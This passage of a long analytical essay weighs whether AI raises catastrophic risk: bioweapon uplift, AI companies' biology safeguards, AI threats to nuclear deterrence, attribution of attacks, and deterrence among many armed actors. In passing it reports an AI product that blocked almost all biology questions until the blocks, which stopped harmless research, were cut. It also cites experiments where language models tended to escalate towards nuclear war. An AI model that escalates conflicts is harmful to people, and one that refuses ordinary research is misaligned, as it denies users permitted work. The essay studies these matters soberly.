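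UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a similar result for written laboratory plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a virology procedure as people with only the internet. UK AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link between heavier use and success at growing cells. UK AISI doesn't report how many people took part or how often a comparison group succeeded, so its laboratory finding is hard to weigh against Hong and colleagues' result.

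These results fit together if AI has removed much of the difficulty of knowing what to do but much less of the difficulty of doing it. Hands-on skill may not always be a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, and that automating laboratory work may become possible too. A group that could send its experiments to a robotic laboratory would need less manual skill, but it would have to get those experiments past the laboratory's operators.

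The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found a more worrying result, a fivefold uplift. If novice attacks became five times as likely and nothing else changed, that estimate would imply that such attacks make up only a quarter of the present risk. The rest would come from sources such as laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists.

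### Why AI companies restrict biology

The leading developers introduced special biological safeguards before anyone had shown that their models could help a novice build a weapon. Anthropic did so in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In a small trial, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require the safeguards but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with ChatGPT Agent and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early-warning level for knowledge about such weapons.

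Anthropic distinguishes two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats its recent models as having crossed the lower threshold, though it says it is hard to be sure, and has concluded that none has crossed the higher one. When it assessed Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the conclusion about the higher threshold much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

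The assessment of Mythos 5.1 that September relied heavily on a small number of experts, who used the model to develop attack scenarios and then rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Of three chemists, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for a world-leading expert. The testers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design.

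Anthropic asked five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included experts in plant disease did slightly better on average, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the other three. The best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. If AI can fill gaps in expertise for defenders, it can presumably do the same for trained attackers, at least in planning.

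Trained people therefore look like the more immediate danger. They can recognise a model's mistakes, and they already have much of the manual skill that the novices lacked. In an earlier Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates also wrote considerably better plans with AI than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. Powerful models could also speed up governments' weapons programmes. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes.

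Anthropic has had trouble deciding how much biology to block. It released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, because a harmful project can look like ordinary research. In August it cut the blocks by about 85 per cent because they were stopping too much harmless work, but it still barred subjects such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newest public version still has strong biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for the version that biomedical researchers need.

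These decisions show that the companies take the risk seriously, but are weak evidence of how large it is. A company that waits for proof may act too late, so a cautious one will restrict some models that turn out to be harmless. Warnings about a model's dangerous abilities also advertise how capable it is.

### Are small attackers becoming more destructive?

If technology steadily gave individuals more destructive power, past attacks should have become deadlier over time. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, noted that people often claim such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. He had yet to see a data series that showed it for any of them.

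Hanson also quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. Recent decades give this claim some support. In 2003 a man set fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and killed 192 people, among the highest tolls for a lone attacker. Centuries ago, an arsonist in a crowded wooden theatre could have killed as many.

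Sandberg reached a similar conclusion by studying the weapons themselves. He used an index by the military historian Trevor Dupuy that estimates how many people standing close together in the open a weapon could kill in an hour. On this measure, the lethality of the deadliest weapons grew faster than exponentially until the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Small groups gained little from the increase because they could afford neither the weapons nor the staff. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

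This is a good reply to the claim that the trend is already under way. It is less reassuring about a new kind of weapon, since no one could have foreseen Hiroshima from a record of the deadliest bombs up to July 1945. Dupuy's index also suits weapons whose effects stop when the attacker stops using them. A contagious disease keeps killing without further spending by the attacker, so its lethality per dollar could be far higher than a rifle's. AI might also do part of the support team's work, which would weaken the limit that Sandberg identified.

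Hanson is still right to put the burden of proof on those who claim that small groups will soon be able to kill millions. That claim is a forecast based on what biology and AI might make possible, and no historical trend supports it.

### How many people would try?

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, is surely right that more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try, but the danger depends heavily on how many. If one in a million would, that is 8,000 people.

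Most terrorists have not tried to kill as many people as possible. In 1975 the terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued that they wanted a large audience more than many deaths, because a massacre could cost them support. He revised this view as attacks became bloodier. Still, the Global Terrorism Database, kept by American researchers, lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, and about half of them killed nobody. Only the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed more than 2,000 people in a day.

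Attacks become rarer as they get deadlier, but more slowly than one might expect. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard studied more than 13,000 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 and found that an attack ten times as deadly was roughly 25 times as rare. If that held for much larger attacks, one that killed a million people would be over 3,000 times as rare as one on the scale of 11 September. However, almost all the attacks they studied used guns or bombs, and an attack with a contagious disease might not follow the same pattern.

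Some people want death on the largest scale. In May 2025 a man who believed that nobody should be brought into the world bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed only himself. Investigators said he had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. Asahara seems to have wanted to bring about the apocalypse he predicted. So Bostrom's apocalyptic residual is real, but a few cases can't show how large it is.

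A scientific career does not rule out such an attack either. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some scientists doubt that the evidence proves his guilt. If the bureau was right, the attacker already had the skill that Aum lacked. The letters warned readers to take antibiotics, which suggests that the attacker was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

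Airline pilots give a rough measure of how often people who could kill many strangers do so. Since 1982, pilots have probably crashed passenger planes on purpose about half a dozen times, although investigators dispute some of the cases. In 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing the 149 other people on board. If there were 200,000 airline pilots on average over that period, roughly one in 1.5 million did this each year.

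At that rate, a million people able to release a dangerous pathogen would carry out about seven attacks in ten years. The true number should be much lower, because most of these pilots seem to have wanted mainly to end their own lives, and they needed only a few minutes alone at the controls. Few of them would have spent months making a pathogen. If one in a hundred would have, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 6 per cent with a million capable people, and an attack would be almost certain with 100 million.

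The small number of biological attacks so far is weak evidence of how many people would attempt one if it were easier. Most killers choose a weapon they know how to use, so some who now choose guns might choose a pathogen if AI made one seem practical.

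## Could AI undo nuclear deterrence between states?

Nuclear states can already kill millions of people without AI, and fear of retaliation is a large part of what restrains them. If AI let one state destroy another's arsenal before the victim could fire it, the attacker would no longer fear retaliation. The danger of nuclear war could then grow even if nobody built a new kind of weapon.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an influential series of online essays, in June 2024. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicts that superintelligence would probably let its owner "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and huge numbers of tiny drones to disable the weapons.

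*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case that does not require superintelligence. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most engineering work could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading country, while its rivals' costs stayed the same.

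### Three ways to disarm a rival

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an attacker could disarm a rival in three ways. It could find and destroy all the rival's weapons, stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, from instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field, and from radar satellites that may pick up a submarine's wake. Pimpale also suggests satellites that use pulses of light to find submarines within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather, and underwater drones to follow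 them. Even without AI, between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But it was never good enough to attempt a disarming strike.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. AI is well suited to finding them, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study. Keeping track of them is harder. Ten minutes after a satellite loses sight of a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, the truck could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If it drives twice as fast, the area is four times as large. An attacker would have to watch almost continuously or use several nuclear warheads on each truck.

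A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier because, as Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the trucks are in their garrisons, the bombers are at their airfields, and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could hit inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a launch.

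An attacker could also try to cut leaders off from their weapons. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network, but also the hardest to assess. A cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, but even a short delay could give the attacker time to destroy more weapons. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for a nuclear weapon to destroy. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister telling their commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if the country's leaders appeared to be dead.

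The attacker's last option is missile defence. It has to find and hit warheads within half an hour of launch, while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. The United States has 44 interceptors, and Pimpale gives each a 55 per cent chance of a hit. He thinks AI could make it affordable to build thousands more on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

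### Would AI make a strike cheap enough?

Pimpale's argument depends on the offence-defence balance. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defence loses a spending race. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defence would win.

That would be a hundredfold fall, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of a hit, the defence needs six to be 99 per cent sure of stopping one warhead. It would therefore still spend six times as much as its opponent, unless AI also made interceptors more accurate.

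Even a tenfold fall in costs looks optimistic on Pimpale's evidence, which comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still pay for manufacturing and launches, which make up 31 to 51 per cent of the total, so their costs would fall only two- or threefold. Pimpale argues that much of the cost of manufacturing is also skilled desk work. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He may be right about such devices, but a tenfold saving would require manufacturing costs to fall by two-thirds or more even if everything else were free.

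Pimpale also expects better accuracy to weaken the moral barrier to a nuclear attack. A missile that lands within a few metres of a silo can destroy it with a much smaller warhead. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders more willing to order one.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not undo what strategists call the nuclear revolution. Before 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. With nuclear weapons, a state can destroy those cities even while its own army is losing. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the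 side that cares more about the dispute may outbid a stronger opponent.

North Korea shows how little wealth counts in such an auction. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, but the two countries have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even a country made enormously rich by AGI still couldn't safely invade a nuclear state.

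He accepts that AGI would change this if it made a disarming strike or a near-perfect defence possible, but thinks both very unlikely. A disarming strike has thousands of steps, and sensors, missiles and people all have to work as planned within a short time. The attacker cannot rehearse it against the real target. Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success, because no data exist on such an attack. Winter-Levy points out that cyberattacks are also hard to rehearse, because testing malware on a rival's real command network could look like the start of a war.

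The defender can also make the attacker's task harder in many ways, several of which need no advanced technology. It can hide trucks under netting and build dummy ones. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence can predict it. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy navies cannot follow.

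Missile defence does not stop weapons that arrive some other way. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, partly because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AGI that can control the minds of a country's leaders, but he suspects nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor concern.

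AI would help the defender too. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that drones could imitate missile submarines, and that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feeds. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a disarming strike may be too complex for any computer, however intelligent its software. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Proofs that a problem is too complex usually apply to finding exact answers in the hardest cases. A computer can often find a good approximate answer, but in a disarming strike an approximate answer leaves some weapons intact.

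Fearon's argument is convincing for states that have large, varied arsenals and time to adapt. It is less reassuring about leaders' judgement, because uncertainty about whether an attack would succeed deters only leaders who recognise it. An overconfident AI adviser could give a president a precise estimate of the chance of success that nobody can check.

### Why 95 per cent is not enough

After a first strike that was 95 per cent effective, the surviving 5 per cent of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do terrible damage to the United States, according to the written summary of the Carnegie interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026).

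Suppose the defender has 300 missiles in separate places, each with one warhead. A strike that destroys 95 per cent of them leaves 15. If each of those killed 200,000 people in a large city, three million would die, more than twice the number of US service members who have died in all of America's wars.

The table shows how small failure rates add up if the attack on each missile succeeds or fails independently. The last column shows the result for a state with only 50 missiles.

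| Chance of destroying each missile | Average survivors out of 300 | Chance that none of 300 survives | Chance that none of 50 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 1 in 5 million | 8% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% | 99.5% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 missiles has only a one in twenty chance of destroying them all. In the earlier example, where the attacker values a province at 10 and would lose 1,000 to retaliation, an attack makes sense only if its overall chance of success is above about 99.1 per cent. With 300 missiles, that means the attack on each one can fail no more than about once in 33,500 tries.

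A small arsenal is much easier to destroy completely. If each strike had a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying its target, an attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every missile in an arsenal of 50. New nuclear states with small arsenals would therefore have more to fear from AI than Russia or the United States would, and more reason to put their weapons on hair-trigger alert.

Real failures would be partly correlated. A decoy that fooled every sensor could save many missiles at once, and a single missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. In the extreme case, the attacker's system either works perfectly or fails completely. If it has a 95 per cent chance of working, 15 missiles still survive on average, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none survive and a 5 per cent chance that all 300 do. Few leaders would launch an attack that carried a 5 per cent chance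 of losing their own country.

Missile defence could stop some of the surviving warheads. Against 15 warheads without decoys, America's current 44 interceptors would stop all but one or two on average, with about a one in five chance of stopping them all. This is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the whole plan workable. But if each missile also released five convincing decoys, the interceptors would face 90 objects, and about 11 of the 15 real warheads would get through.

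The podcast's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that an attack with five weapons is very different from one with 300. Strategists disagree about how much this matters. Most academics think a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, so an attacker gains little by destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal. American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, because losing two cities is much better than losing twenty.

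The difference would matter most in a crisis, when striking first is most tempting. A leader who already fears an attack with all 300 missiles might prefer to strike first and face 15. If damage rose in proportion to the number of warheads, striking first would lower the expected damage whenever the leader thought an attack more than 5 per cent likely. The true threshold is probably higher, because the first few warheads would hit the largest cities.

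### Fear of a breakthrough

States may go to war over an AI capability that doesn't exist. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. The volume's editors conclude that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack first even if such a strike were impossible. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that if a state were about to reach superintelligence, other countries would see a national security emergency and might threaten sabotage.

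Such a preventive attack would aim to stop or delay the rival's AI programme. It might target data centres, chip factories, power stations, the models themselves or the people who build them. The attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks or assassination. A country that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from catching up.

Mueller does not think the AGI race is likely to lead to war, though he compares a country that expects to lose it to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive early work and then copy them. Leaders usually avoid risks they recognise as large, and a missile attack on American or Chinese data centres would be obvious and extremely dangerous. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites in the Middle East, but none of the countries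 they hit could reply with nuclear weapons.

Mueller worries more about small, secret attacks. A state that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation, and the victim's response could start a larger war. He advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. That may be difficult for the United States, because companies attract investors by making such claims.

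False beliefs can also change how states handle their own nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the mere impression that a rival can locate a state's weapons could weaken deterrence, because the state would have to take even ambiguous signs of attack seriously. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the related argument that beliefs about technological progress affect how much risk a country will take in putting AI into its nuclear systems. A government that overestimates its rival's AI might connect its own unreliable AI to its early-warning network.

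### The dangerous interval

Defenders have good countermeasures, but they need time to deploy them. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensors would have improved as much as they would have in a century at the old rate. The last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers expected by the end of its service life.

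The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, and that AI could end this. Winter-Levy agrees that the risk depends on whether one side turns AI into a military advantage faster than the other can adapt. Software improvements worry him most. Anyone can see a country launching thousands of satellites, but a rival might not notice that the country's AI had learned to find the rival's missile trucks in images the country already had.

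The opportunity would probably be hard to use. Pimpale estimates that building the satellites, missiles and interceptors would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead in AI. If the American lead over China stayed at about seven months, China could have equally good AI long before the Americans finished building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a small lead would be enough, and note that a rival might close the gap by stealing the leading model. Pimpale replies that the gap could grow once AI does more AI research and governments stop secrets from leaking. Russia is in a weaker position than China because it has no comparable AI industry, but it doesn't need one to use netting, decoys and extra patrols.

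The quickest countermeasures are also among the most dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect frightened governments to let more officers launch nuclear weapons, or to build systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weak state might threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system.

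These measures protect against a disarming strike but make accidents more likely. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt a false warning that an automatic system might have acted on. Bombs hidden in an enemy's cities would be worse still, because the state that placed them could lose control of them, and the country that found one might treat it as an act of war. Pimpale expects governments to enlarge their arsenals and shorten decision times even before anyone has built a system that could disarm them.

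Uncertainty could also make leaders more cautious. The Modern War Institute's article suggests that widespread deception may drive an arms race but also discourage a first strike, because no state could trust its information about an enemy's weapons. Technical opportunity alone has not been enough to start a nuclear war, since the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 to attack the Soviet Union.

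### The old risk beneath the new weapons

AI will probably not free any major power from the fear of nuclear retaliation, at least while its rivals have time to respond. The nuclear danger would then remain, and pathogens, drones and cyberattacks would add to it. A world of many weapons of mass destruction would be safer each year than the nuclear era only if AI reduced the nuclear risk by more than the new weapons added.

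AI might somewhat reduce the risk of nuclear war. Better warning systems could produce fewer false alarms, and good analysis could help leaders understand each other's intentions. But AI could also make crises worse, even if it doesn't enable one state to disarm another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite experiments in which language models showed worrying tendencies to escalate towards nuclear war. They also fear that cheap autonomous weapons would let states seriously harm each other without clearly crossing a nuclear threshold, until one of them responded with much greater force.

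Deterrence would not prevent every war either. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with much better AI to win more proxy wars, in which great powers support opposing sides abroad. Nuclear threats would not be believable in such wars, because neither power's survival is at stake. The country with better AI might therefore start more proxy wars, though it could still avoid invading a nuclear rival.

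The nuclear risk seems more likely to grow than to shrink while states adapt to AI, mainly because of accidents and crises. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent, doubling it to 2 per cent would raise the risk over ten years from about 10 to 18 per cent. The doubling is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how much the risk would rise if states made launch decisions faster. Larger arsenals would also make any nuclear war more likely to kill 1.2 billion people.

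## Could deterrence hold among many actors with several weapons?

Fear of retaliation will probably continue to restrain the major nuclear powers. Whether it could also restrain many more actors, armed with pathogens, malware and drones, depends on whether five conditions that nuclear deterrence has relied on still hold. The victim could identify the attacker. The attacker had cities and a government that the victim could destroy, and enough of the victim's weapons would survive to do it. The leaders wanted to live. Both sides also recognised a clear line between nuclear and other attacks, since nobody could mistake a nuclear explosion for anything else.

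| Condition | Pathogens | Cyberattack | Drones | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacker | Doubtful, since an outbreak may look natural | Usually, but often months later | Wreckage helps, but the launch site may reveal little | Likely after a bombing, less likely after an outbreak |
| Target to punish | Yes, if a state attacks | Yes, if a state attacks | Yes, if a state attacks | Often only the members themselves |
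| Surviving forces | Easy to hide but slow to take effect | Useless once the enemy repairs the flaw | Easy to hide and scatter | The victim's forces survive but have little to aim at |
| Clear threshold | Yes, once people know it was an attack | No agreed line | No, since attacks can grow gradually | Yes for mass killing |
| Leaders who want to live | Nearly all governments | Nearly all governments | Nearly all governments | Not always |

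Small groups meet the conditions for deterrence least well. After al-Qaeda's September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the Afghan government that had sheltered the group, which gave other governments a reason to police armed groups on their soil. But Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in Tokyo, was based in Japan, so the Japanese government had no foreign host to threaten and could only arrest the members. Prison and execution deter many criminals, but not the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

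Pathogens, malware and small drones would easily survive a first strike, because a state can keep them in freezers, on computers and in shipping containers. This helps deterrence less than it seems to, because a state has to reveal something about a weapon to frighten an enemy with it. An enemy that learns about a software flaw can repair it, and one that learns about a pathogen may be able to prepare a vaccine. A missile submarine, by contrast, still deters a rival that knows exactly what its missiles can do.

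Thresholds for retaliation are hard to set when attacks can vary widely in scale. NATO's members agreed in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their promise to defend one another, but they decide case by case and have never said how much damage it would take. An attacker can start small and see what the victim tolerates. Even a declared threshold may not deter attacks. President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line" in 2012, and a year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes but accepted a promise that Syria would hand over its stockpile. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin in 2017.

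### Finding the attacker

People who kill on a large scale with ordinary weapons rarely stay anonymous. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press (2013) studied a decade of terrorist incidents to judge whether a state could arm terrorists with a nuclear weapon and escape blame. Investigators identified the guilty group in 97 per cent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a summary of the same research, puts the figure at 73 per cent for high-casualty attacks in general. It adds that investigators are more likely to solve deadlier attacks because governments put more effort into them. Investigators rely mainly on intercepted phone calls, informers and tips from allies, and much less on laboratory analysis of the weapon.

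Lieber and Press think investigators could easily trace a terrorist group to its state sponsor. Few states sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one or two sponsors. Of those sponsors, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A government would also entrust such a weapon only to a group it had worked with for years, which would make the link easier to find.

This is a good argument about nuclear weapons, but it depends on there being few suspects. If AI made a weapon easy to build, a group might not need a sponsor. Most of the attacks that Lieber and Press counted also involved guns or bombs, so investigators knew at once that a crime had taken place.

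It may take a long time even to find out how a disease outbreak began. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, and made 751 people ill. Health officials blamed restaurant workers who had handled the food. They learned that the outbreak was deliberate about a year later, after Rajneesh publicly accused some of his own followers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists three later cases in which investigators struggled to establish the origin: the anthrax letters of 2001, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007, and COVID-19.

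American specialists have begun to treat this as a weakness in deterrence. CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports renewed interest in the Pentagon in adapting deterrence to biological weapons. Experts widely expect an attacker to use such weapons secretly, so CGSR considers fast detection and attribution central to deterrence. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, call both punishment and denial "increasingly insufficient" against biological threats. They want a national system for quickly determining whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. It would include a permanent version of FELIX, an American intelligence programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) also calls for investment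 in tracing microbes.

AI can help with part of this work. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a program to recognise laboratories by the way they engineer DNA. It picked the right laboratory out of more than 1,300 about 70 per cent of the time. But those laboratories had no reason to disguise their work. An attacker could imitate someone else's methods, or use a natural strain with no engineering to detect.

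Governments have traced major cyberattacks, though often slowly. The NotPetya malware attack began in June 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018. That same month, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Security researchers recognized that the clues were false, and American prosecutors later charged Russian officers.

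Knowing the attacker does not guarantee a response. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq and briefly halved the country's oil output. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack. American and Saudi officials blamed Iran and displayed wreckage as evidence, but neither the United States nor Saudi Arabia bombed Iran.

Even unreliable attribution can deter a government with a lot to lose. In the earlier example, a state could gain a province worth 10 but would lose 1,000 to retaliation. A 1 per cent chance that the victim will identify and punish the state makes its expected loss as large as the gain.

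The victim needs much more certainty, because retaliating against the wrong country would be a disaster. Suppose a test implicates the guilty state 95 per cent of the time and an innocent state 5 per cent of the time. With nine armed states, the victim has eight suspects. If all are equally likely beforehand, a state the test implicates has a 73 per cent chance of being guilty. With 100 armed states, the chance is only 16 per cent. Other intelligence would shorten the list of suspects, but the victim would need more of it as the number of armed states grew.

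### Restraint with gas and germs

Chemical weapons provide the best evidence that mutual deterrence can work without nuclear weapons. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it against German cities. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would never use gas first but would retaliate in kind. The Allies backed these threats by keeping gas near the front. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at Bari, in Italy, that was secretly carrying mustard gas for possible retaliation. The gas killed dozens of people, but the accident did not start a gas war.

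The circumstances favoured deterrence. Each side knew who its enemy was, could reach the enemy's cities and had stocks of gas that would survive an attack. The limit was also clear. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that two enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas a rule allowing some gas would raise questions about how much, where and against whom.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon worries slightly less about governments with chemical and biological weapons than about individuals and small groups with them, partly because governments can deter each other. He notes that the political scientist Gregory Koblentz had given several reasons to expect the use of biological weapons to grow, but that it has not grown so far.

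This record may make deterrence look stronger than it is. The two sides gave up fairly little by holding back, because neither could expect gas alone to win the war. A weapon expected to bring complete victory to whoever used it first would be a much harder test of deterrence.

### Herd's one-shot game

Seth Herd's essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a situation that would test deterrence. Herd assumes that AGI will follow its owner's orders and that more and more owners will have an AGI able to improve itself without human help. An owner could order their AGI to hide, build factories that build more factories, and invent weapons until it could defeat everyone else. It might do this underground, or even far from Earth. The first owner to try would probably win and the losers would get no second chance, so Herd likens the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only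 once.

A game between two players, A and B, shows what leads to this conclusion. The numbers are invented and represent A's payoff. B faces the same choice.

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **No retaliation:** A waits | 3 | 0 |
| **No retaliation:** A attacks | 5 | 1 |
| **Retaliation survives:** A waits | 3 | 0 |
| **Retaliation survives:** A attacks | 1 | 1 |

Without retaliation, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Attacking gets A 5 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B attacks. The same is true for B, so both attack and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

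If B can retaliate, attacking a peaceful B gets A only 1, while waiting gets 3. A now has a reason to attack only if it thinks B is likely to attack, which with these payoffs means a chance above two in three. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, reaches the same result for nuclear weapons. In its example, each side gets 0 if neither strikes. If one side strikes and the other retaliates, the attacker gets −2 and the other side gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. Striking is still tempting when war looks certain, because it weakens the enemy's retaliation. If both sides' retaliatory forces were perfectly safe, a first strike would not reduce the damage, and that temptation would disappear.

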